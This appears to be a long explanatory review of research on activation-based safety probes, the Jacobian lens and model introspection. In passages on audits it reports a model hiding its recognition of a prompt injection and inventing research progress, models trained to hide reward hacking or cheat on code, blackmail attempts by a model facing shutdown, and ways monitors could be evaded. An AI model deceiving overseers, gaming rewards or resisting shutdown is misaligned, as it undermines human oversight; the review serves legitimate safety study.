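| 1 | A only | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | A only | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | B only | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | B only | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Model A refuses requests 1 and 2, which score 8 and 5, and answers requests 3 and 4, which score 6 and 2. Pairing each refused request with each answered one gives four pairs. The refused request scores higher in three of them, so π_AB is 0.75. If model B's detector gives the same scores, the requests that B refuses score higher in only one pair of four, so π_BA is 0.25 and Π is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. If B's detector instead gives the scores in the last column, B's refused requests score higher in three pairs of four, so π_BA is 0.75 and Π is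 0.5.

For comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated Π for the probability that the model's reply begins with a typical refusal word, a score that certainly reflects the model's decision. Π was 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another. It was below 1 partly because the refusal labels contained errors.

On the first set, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last template token. It measured something largely the same for every model at the end of the request, but followed the individual model's decision just before the reply. On the second set, where the researchers reworded every request, the figures were 0.05 and 0.42.

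A second test supported this. Among harmful requests that the other models refused equally often, Latent Guard's score at the last template token predicted a model's own refusals with a median AUROC of 0.76. At the last token of the request, the median was 0.59, and the AUROC was clearly above chance in only 6 of the 15 models.

A Π near 0 only rules out a detector that mainly follows one model's own decision. It does not prove that the detector measures harm, because a detector that follows wording also gives a Π near 0, and so would one that follows any part of the refusal plan that all the models share.

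Wording and refusal also affect each other, as Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. He prepared three versions of 647 harmful requests, with the same aim but varying bluntness. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a linear probe caught 67% of the indirect requests that the model refused, but only 21% of those it answered.

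Karne also measured each request along a harmfulness direction at its last token. For 284 requests, the model refused the direct version but answered the indirect one, and the indirect version scored 2.4 standard deviations lower than the direct one. The answered requests still scored above the average harmless request, but most didn't pass a threshold that kept false alarms at 1%. The model's internal signal of harm had weakened along with its tendency to refuse, so the probe had no strong hidden judgement to recover on the requests where it was most needed.

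### Why one detector caught 44% and refusals caught 32%

Mishra and colleagues next measured how many harmful requests each detector caught, using 2,248 requests reworded to make harmful ones look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. The harmful requests contained slang, misspellings, persuasive justifications or jailbreaks. Some harmless requests used the same kind of jailbreak, and others contained violent-sounding words.

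The researchers treated each model's refusals as a detector. The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They then set every other detector's threshold to produce the same number of false alarms as the refusals.

At this matched false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful requests when it used the last token of the request, as its designers intended. It caught 44% at the last template token, compared with 32% for the refusals. These are medians across models, and the median improvement within a model was smaller, at 7.4 percentage points. Latent Guard did clearly better than the refusals in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

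This looks like evidence that the activations contain more about harm than the model acts on. The source of the extra detections suggests otherwise. If r is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the detector catches a share h_ref of those and a share h_ans of the ones the model answers, then

gain = (1 − r) × h_ans − r × (1 − h_ref)

The detector can at best match the refusals on requests that the model refused, so any gain has to come from requests counted as answered. With the median values, the model refuses 320 of 1,000 harmful requests. The detector catches 94% of these, missing about 19, and 18% of the other 680, or about 122, for a net gain of about 103 requests. This is less than the 120 implied by the gap between 44% and 32% because medians taken separately do not combine exactly.

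Many of the requests labelled as answered had not received a real answer, because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. For example, when asked for statistics that insulted blonde people, Qwen3-8B replied that no credible evidence supported the claim. This counted as an answer because it contained no listed phrase. When a language model checked the replies to 135 harmful requests labelled as answered, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, harmless versions of what the user had asked for, or refusals without a listed phrase.

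Much of the gain therefore came from recognising reluctance that the labels missed. The audit does not show that the whole gain came from this, because it sampled answered requests in general rather than those the detector flagged. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 flagged replies and found that three or four complied outright, including a fake news report of an imminent earthquake in Tokyo.

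Two other results link the gain to refusal. Directions designed to detect refusal caught 40–45% of harmful requests at the same position, about as many as Latent Guard. Training on more examples labelled for harm also made linear probes at that position worse, although it should have improved a probe that detected a judgement of harm. With 100 examples per class, the median probe did 8.2 percentage points better than the refusals. With 2,000, it did 2.5 points worse, and its Π dropped from 0.25 to 0.12.

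The same pattern held across all 38 detectors. Those with a Π of at least 0.25 beat the refusals by 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. No detector had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. The detectors that improved most on the model's refusals also predicted those refusals, so they could not serve as an independent check on them.

Mishra and colleagues also explain why Latent Guard had looked so effective against persuasion and jailbreaks. When they set thresholds on ordinary harmless requests instead of reworded ones, a linear probe at the last token of the request flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that models had answered and 79% of the jailbreaks. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests, so it was reacting to unusual wording as well as to harm.

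The study did not test probes that combine many tokens, such as those Google and Anthropic built. Each threshold depended on only about 24 flagged harmless requests per model. Models can also be optimised so that their activations evade monitors, which the study did not cover.

### When probes beat a text-only baseline

Li, Yang and colleagues at Fujitsu reached a more favourable result in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026). They trained linear probes on four models using harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, then froze the probes and tested them on 800 prompts from Aegis 2.0, half of them unsafe. The probes' AUROC was between 0.873 and 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a text-only classifier trained on the same requests and then frozen.

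This test improves on the usual one by drawing both classes from the same collection, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising a prompt's source. The researchers also fixed the layer and settings before looking at any Aegis labels.

The conflict with Mishra and colleagues is smaller than it looks, mainly because the baselines differ. Li and colleagues used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. Suppose the training examples describe money-mule recruitment as "forward a payment", and a new message says "pass the cash along". TF-IDF cannot connect the two phrases. A language model has learned from other text that they mean similar things, so a probe trained on its activations for the first phrase can also detect the second.

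A sentence embedding can also make that connection. It is a list of numbers that a separate, usually much smaller network produces to represent a text's meaning. Mishra and colleagues included both kinds of baseline and trained all of the following on the same 2,000 examples per class. The probes used the last token of the request.

| Classifier | Sees | AUROC on reworded requests | Harmful requests caught at the matched false-alarm rate |
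|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | Words | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embedding with logistic regression | Text, through a separate network | 0.79 | 33% |
| Sentence embedding with a small neural network | Text, through a separate network | 0.81 | 35% |
| Linear probe | The model's activations | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network probe | The model's activations | 0.81 | 36% |

The probes also beat TF-IDF here, but they roughly tied with the sentence embeddings. Li and colleagues did not include a sentence-embedding baseline in their Aegis test. Their result shows that activations contain more information than word counts, but the extra information could be ordinary knowledge of what sentences mean.

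The training and test data also favoured different outcomes. The TF-IDF classifier in *Latent Safety Probes* was a weaker baseline because it learned from about 700 distinct requests, compared with 4,000 from many collections in the other study. The Aegis prompts came from a new source, whereas Mishra and colleagues chose rewordings that made harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful.

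Li and colleagues probed the last token before the reply, where a planned refusal is easiest to detect. They showed this by training a second set of probes to predict whether the model's reply would be unsafe. Among harmful requests alone, these probes predicted the outcome with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.97. When Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for a graphic description of domestic violence, the probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998 and the probe for unsafe replies gave 0.069. Training on different labels can therefore produce different probes at the same position. But Li and colleagues did not test whether the probes for harmful requests were partly detecting refusal on the Aegis prompts.

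*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that probes trained on XSTest, where harmless and harmful prompts contain the same alarming words, clearly beat a text classifier on that dataset. Their lead was smaller on OR-Bench, a collection by other authors, where the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84 across four models, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

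Mishra and colleagues found two cases where probes also outperformed sentence embeddings. On harmful requests with persuasive justifications, linear probes at the last token of the request had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the equivalent embedding classifier, with a clear lead in all 15 models. This advantage appeared only with 2,000 examples per class.

The other case involved harmless requests with violent-sounding words, such as a request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. When the researchers set the detection threshold by the false-alarm rate on these requests alone, the same kind of probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than the model's refusals. The embedding classifier with a small neural network caught only 3 points more. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wording, compared with 4% for the refusals.

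These two cases are the study's best evidence for a judgement beyond the text, because the embedding classifiers had learned from the same examples. They could also mean only that a large language model understands sentences better than the small network that produced the embeddings. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, is a stronger text-only detector that answers yes-or-no questions about a text with a probability. Without access to the other models' activations, it caught 67% of the harmful reworded requests at the matched false-alarm rate. This was more than any of the 38 activation-based detectors caught, so some of the harm they missed could be detected from the words alone.

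## Which internal states can reach words

A probe can use any part of an activation, but the model's answer may depend on only a small part of it. If so, a probe could detect that a message recruits money mules by using information that doesn't affect what the model says about the message. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) proposes a way to separate the part of an activation that the model can express in words from the rest. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

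### The Jacobian lens

Suppose researchers slightly change the activation h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activations at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the effect at a position t′ is roughly proportional:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) × change in h_ℓ,t

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final activation changes per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier activation.

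A Jacobian depends on the text. If a model is working out how many legs a spider has, strengthening its representation of "spider" may push it towards saying "8", while in a story the same change may push it towards "web". To find what an activation tends to make the model say in general, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

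J_ℓ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

The last step uses the model's own output layer, W_U, a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, produces a ranked list of the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, on average over many contexts.

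For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words. The output layer scores "gift" by the first number and "scam" by the second. The Jacobian has rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) in one text and rows (0, 0) and (1, 2) in another, so the average has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Without the rescaling, the J-lens turns an activation of (2, 1) into (0 × 2 + 1 × 1, 1 × 2 + 1 × 1) = (1, 3), so "scam" ranks first.

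An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the output layer directly to the activation. In the example, it would use (2, 1) and rank "gift" first. The logit lens works well in late layers, where activations are already close to the form the output layer needs, but poorly in earlier ones. On a question that required Claude to identify Mars before answering "red", the top J-lens words in successive layers were "color", "Mars" and "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but fragments such as "vah" before that.

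The J-lens is also limited to certain layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, its lists name concepts that the model is using. In the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they only predict the next token.

### The J-space

The J-lens assigns each token a direction, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row in the product W_U J_ℓ. In the example, the vector for "scam" is (1, 1). Because a model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in an activation, a combination of enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, with no negative amounts:

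h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, where every a is at least 0

Each v is a J-lens vector, and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all points such a sum can produce. Any activation is the sum of the closest point in the J-space and a remainder.

The researchers applied this split to vectors for single concepts. To get each vector, they asked Claude to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, held a median of only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance (its squared length).

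### Swapping and clamping

To test which part affects the model's words, the researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens list. The researchers then measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors each activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. After this change, Claude answered "Rugby".

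That result follows partly from the definition, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words. Comparing the J-space parts of the concept vectors with the remainders is more informative. The researchers repeated the swap with only the J-space parts, then with only the remainders, after scaling every change to the same size. A swap succeeded if it moved the new item from outside the model's ten most likely answers into the top five.

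| What the researchers swapped | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The 5% success rate could mean that the remainder has its own, weaker route to words, or that later layers use the remainder to work out the concept again and write it into the J-space. To separate these explanations, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainders while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their values from an unmodified run, at every layer and position. The success rate fell to zero, so in this experiment the remainder affected the answer only by first changing the J-space.

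The clamping result suggests that information in the remainder has no direct route to a verbal report, but it also shows that the model can sometimes move such information into the J-space. A probe that works on the remainder may therefore detect information that the model could report under other conditions.

The split was less sharp for reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify a spider without naming it, and swapping "spider" for "ant" internally changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, the researchers found a direction for the unstated concept by comparing average activations, as in a difference-of-means probe. Only 10–15% of the direction's variance was in the J-space. Swapping that part produced the new answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 28% of trials, or 6% with clamping.

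The model's structure may explain why J-space has so much influence despite being small. In the middle layers, the next layer's neurons amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small set of attention heads, the components that copy information between positions, also carried J-space content forward. When researchers switched off the 1% of heads that did this most, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions. But the model then reported concepts they had injected into its activations only 9% of the time, down from 54%.

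Results were weaker on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on it with two colleagues and describes them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and he thinks this may be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is less capable. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some shared internal space and that the J-lens gives partial access to it, but he isn't persuaded by every detail of the original account.

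### Using a property without its label

A model can use a property of a text without the property's name appearing in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by giving Claude the same passage after each of two questions. One question asked for the next word, which required Claude to use a property such as tense without naming it, and the other asked Claude to name the property.

In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top J-lens words anywhere in the passage. When asked what part of speech would come next, Claude answered correctly, and words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions. The word "past" appeared only when the question was about when the events took place. Passages that tested dialect, register, grammatical number and tone gave similar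 results. Claude's next word fitted the property every time, so Claude was using the property whether or not the question asked about it.

The researchers also compared the J-lens with probes for four properties, including tense and programming language. For each property, they built a difference-of-means probe and removed the J-space part of its direction. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed low in the J-lens ranking. When they told Claude to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, "past" rose in the ranking but the probe's score barely changed.

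This is close to detection without description, because a probe detects a property whose label the model is not ready to say. But Claude can name the past tense when asked, so the experiment shows only that a label can be absent at one moment.

### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The same information can affect one answer through the J-space and another without passing through it. The researchers showed Claude eight passages and swapped the J-lens vector for each passage's language with another language's, such as "Spanish" with "French". After the Spanish-French swap, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when the researchers had inserted a French sentence.

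The word "Spanish" appeared on the J-lens list about equally often in all these tasks, so a word's presence there does not prove that the current task depends on it. In another experiment, Claude continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke each line in roughly the right place. This requires some record of how many characters the line contains, but no numbers appeared on the J-lens lists during the task. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions and Claude answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but the same swap did not move the line break.

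A single J-space representation can also serve several purposes. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that a single swap of "France" for "China" changes Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full study, such swaps worked best with countries, succeeding in 42 of 48 trials. They succeeded in none of the 48 trials with number words, and in 76 of 192 trials across all four categories. The researchers could not tell whether Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that the J-lens does not capture.

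The researchers tested what Claude can do without most of its J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for words Claude was about to output. Even the most extensive removal barely changed Claude's performance on multiple-choice questions, judging whether sentences were grammatical and classifying text as positive or negative. But accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero.

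Answering yes or no to whether a message is harmful may depend less on the J-space than naming the category of harm does, since Claude could still classify text and notice a change of language in these experiments. A model might then correctly call a message harmful but fail to say what kind of harm it involves. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this with harmful messages.

### What a probe can read and a report can miss

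Splitting an activation into its J-space part and its remainder also splits a linear probe's score:

w · h + b = w · h_J + w · h_rest + b

Suppose a stranger's request to "look after" some money differs from an ordinary favour only in h_rest. The second term can push the probe's score over its threshold while h_J stays the same, and so does the list of words the model is ready to say. A probe can therefore, in principle, detect a harmful category that the model cannot describe.

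The 93% figure measures the length of a vector, so it does not show how often this happens or how much the model knows but cannot report. Both parts of the vector for France carry information about France, so a probe that uses the remainder may be reading a concept also in the J-space. Much of the remainder also has little to do with nameable concepts. When the researchers broke activations down into smaller features, those outside the J-space mostly related to grammar and formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

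The experiments also used concepts that have names, including sports, countries, languages and tenses. They did not test a harmful category without a name. Such a category would remain undescribed only if it stayed out of the J-space even when someone asked about it. The tactic of small favours, for instance, might enter the J-space through words such as "trust", "favour" and "debt".

### Harm-related words in safety audits

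The harms that Gurnee and colleagues found with the J-lens also had names. In one test, a user said their pain had gone after they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the model was still reading the sentence, its J-lens list included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, the list included "safe" instead. Before the model was trained as an assistant, its list included "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. An assessment of harm can enter the J-space before the model begins to reply, and assistant training can affect when it does.

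Sometimes the model left such an assessment out of its reply. During an audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's J-lens list included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", as in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or false information in material a model reads. In its reply, the model did not mention the results and described invented research progress instead. A monitor with access only to the reply would have had no sign that the model had recognised the attack, although the words for it were available.

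The J-lens lists of two deliberately flawed models also showed signs of their flaws on ordinary requests. Researchers had trained one model to exploit known biases in the systems that scored its replies, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared on its lists even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never on those of a comparison model without this training. The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared on its lists as it began to answer ordinary coding requests.

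The most striking audit result is harder to interpret. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early on its J-lens lists, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words like these, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda points out that the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing those words. Writing them affects what a model does next, so the result may provide little evidence about awareness that the model never expressed.

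Such cases are better evidence that models leave out things they could say than that they lack the words for them. They also do not show that a J-lens monitor would catch every harmful plan. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as Claude's line breaks do.

### What the lens cannot show

The J-lens can list only single tokens, so it showed "photosynthesis" as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". Another version, the template lens, can list longer words because it is built from passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became much worse as words got longer. However, someone has to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance, so it does not help with categories that nobody has named.

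The J-lens can also miss a concept that the model uses, because it displays only single tokens. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express whole phrases, and Nanda found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared on its J-lens lists for puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When he and his colleagues subtracted these tokens' directions from the activations, Qwen became worse at recognising the kind of text it was reading. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations that the J-lens cannot display because no single token expresses them. His results are preliminary, but they suggest that a model may have a concept, and may be able to describe it in several words, even when the J-lens list is empty or unhelpful.

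A list of words also omits how the concepts relate to each other. "Stranger", "money" and "danger" could describe a threat to the user or a threat from the user. In one audit, an automated investigator had to judge whether a model knew that its answer had earned a hidden reward. The J-lens list included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator found too ambiguous to decide. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 on that case with the list, and 10 with a method that describes activations in sentences. The comparison was biased towards the sentence method, because that method had supplied the reference answers.

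Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as an approximation of whatever shared space the model uses. Some of its lists make no sense to them, and they do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could report or whether the lens fails there. They also do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, so nobody can predict whether a particular harmful category will enter it when someone asks the right question.

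### Comparison with the human workspace

The study takes its title from global workspace theory, an account of how people become aware of information. According to the theory, specialised brain processes run mostly unconsciously, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the J-space with this theory, which they helped to develop. They see close parallels because J-space content can be reported, serves many tasks and makes up a small part of all processing. However, access to an intermediate result does not guarantee access to the process that produced it. They note that people often give mistaken accounts of their own thinking, and that earlier Anthropic research found that a model's explanation of how it had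 added two numbers did not match the method it had used.

They also found differences between the brain and language models. In the brain, activity circulates between regions and can sustain a thought, while a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The human workspace also admits information in an all-or-nothing way, which the first draft of the Anthropic study had not shown for Claude. Gurnee and colleagues later tested this by blending the inputs for two country names. Early layers reflected the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, activations usually settled on one country. Butlin and colleagues, who study AI consciousness, add that a language model may not contain separate specialised modules, so it is unclear whether its workspace coordinates modules as the theory describes.

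Dehaene and Naccache suggested further tests, including one that separates naming a concept from deliberately avoiding it. The researchers gave Claude sentences that implied a concept. For example, they described a trip with croissants and the Louvre to imply France, then asked Claude to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Removing the direction from later layers made Claude less likely to say "France" in either case. The layer at which researchers read or change an activation can therefore affect whether they find a concept the model is using to control its answer or a word it is about to say.

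Another proposal is to test whether the J-space represents a model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge. This could help show when a model answers "I don't know" because the information has not reached the J-space. The closest result so far comes from telling Claude not to think about something while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared on the J-lens list anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the model's training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself may have produced "damn", rather than the model recognizing that it had failed.

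## How accurately models report their own internal states

The J-space experiments show which concepts a model can put into words, but not whether its statements about itself are true. Suppose the messaging company's model allows a money-mule message and answers "no" when asked, "Did anything about that message register as wrong?" The company cannot check the answer, because nobody knows what the activations should have contained. Researchers avoid this problem by putting something known into the activations.

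### Concept injection

Concept injection means adding the vector for a known concept to a model's activations, then asking whether the model notices it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to test Anthropic's Claude models. He made each vector as in the J-space experiments, from a model's activation when he asked it to "Tell me about" a word such as "bread". He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its neural network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed the question and replied, he changed the activation h at one layer:

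h′ = h + α v

Here v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. In control trials, he injected nothing.

The text is the same in both kinds of trial, so the model cannot find the answer by reading it. The researcher determines the correct answer, which is "yes, bread" when v is the vector for bread and "no" when α is 0.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model replied coherently, said it had detected something and then named the right concept. The order mattered because the model could otherwise write "bread" for no apparent reason, read its own words and infer that someone had interfered.

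Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the Claude models in public use reported an injection in 100 control trials, so they were not simply inclined to say "yes". The injection itself might still have pushed them towards "yes", so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found that the model did not say "yes" more often.

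An injected concept can affect a model's words even when the model reports not detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. Someone checking a model for an unknown harm would have to ask this vaguer kind of question.

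### Noticing an injection without naming it

A model could detect a change in its internal state without identifying the change. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured detection and identification separately by injecting 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer where detection was best, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials with a usable reply, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, which had none (30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

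Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If Qwen had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should instead have resembled the right answer, such as "river" for "ocean".

Lederman and Mahowald then changed how often the model named the injected concept while leaving how often it noticed the injection mostly unchanged. They edited the start of the conversation so that the model appeared to have replied "Bread." instead of "Ok." to the instructions. This hint improved naming more than noticing at every layer. In a test on Qwen alone, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen noticed the injection almost as often, but for injections in later layers, far fewer replies contained the concept. Its wrong guesses also came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on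 the layer. These results fit an account in which the model detects a disturbance, guesses its content, and sometimes reaches the right word because the continuing injection makes that word more likely.

Here, something in the model separates disturbed activations from normal ones, but the model can only answer "yes" when asked about a disturbance, without describing its content. Similarly, the messaging company's model might correctly report that something is wrong with a message, but then describe a typical scam instead of the actual problem. If the company dismissed the warning because the explanation was wrong, it would lose useful information.

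The result depends on the setup. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, which suggests a bias towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald therefore used other layers for their later tests. Even at one of those layers, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, though it reported injections more often. The blog post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a test of the same Llama model that produced no successes in 400 trials.

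### A default answer of "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3 27B arrives at its answer. The paper breaks the computation in each layer into features, components that respond to particular patterns. Some late-layer features, called gates, are active when nothing unusual has happened and push the model towards "No". Hundreds of thousands of others, called evidence carriers, each respond weakly to certain disturbances. Evidence carriers are most common just after the injection layer. Together they suppress the gates, and with enough suppression the model can answer "Yes".

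To test this account, the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during injections, and the model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They measured naming separately, by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected an injected thought and letting it complete the sentence. Resetting the gates lowered correct naming less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming relies mostly on other parts of the model. The gates may also help explain guesses like "apple", because combining many kinds of evidence into one yes-or-no signal discards what the evidence was about.

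Training creates much of this default. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. OLMo, an open model with published training stages, became able to tell trials with an injection from trials without one when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies.

Training can also suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. If so, models sometimes answer "no" when they could report an injection.

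### Signals that fade before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the 64-layer model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then switched the injection off before asking about it. The model could answer correctly only by using stored results of its earlier processing.

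With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Judging by its answers, the model appeared to have no information about the injection. The researchers then used the logit lens to estimate the probability of each answer at each layer. A difference between trials with and without an injection emerged around layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62. In those layers, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, but it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

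Next, they added a document to the prompt that explained how a model might access its earlier processing and quoted the summary of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without an injection. Filler text of the same length had only a small effect with this question.

It was hard to predict which prompt would work. The best accuracy, 84%, came from meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The failure of one prompt is therefore weak evidence that every prompt would fail.

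The late layers also contained some information about the injected content. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, the logit lens at layer 62 identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". This does not refute the finding that models detect injections without identifying their content, because the list supplied the candidates. Lederman and Mahowald also argue that an injection can leave traces the model does not recognise, a limit that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept.

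### Whether "yes" means that the model noticed

A simpler explanation is that injections make models less certain about everything. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post about tests on 14 open models, makes this case using the gap d between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". If these are the only two answers, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Suppose an injection raises d, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", by 5 on every question. If d starts at −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, and the model still answers "no". If d starts at −4 for "Did you detect an injected thought?", the probability rises from 2% to 73%. The second result looks like detection, although d rose by the same amount on both questions. Lindsey could have missed such a shift on his control questions, because he counted answers and did not measure d.

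Injections tended to move d towards zero, whether the model had favoured "yes" or "no". On average across models, the shift was no larger for the question about injections than for factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions. The models were about as likely to confirm an injected thought about oceans when the injected concept was very different, such as masquerades, as when it was oceans. The post concludes that uncertainty produces the "yes" and that the active injection then supplies the concept's name, an effect it calls concept leakage.

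The result for mismatched concepts agrees with Lederman and Mahowald, who also found little access to content. The studies disagree on whether "yes" reflects anything beyond a general loss of confidence. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections greatly increased the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the middle layers when they asked about injections, but decreased it when they asked unrelated questions with an obvious "no" answer. A general loss of confidence would not produce this difference.

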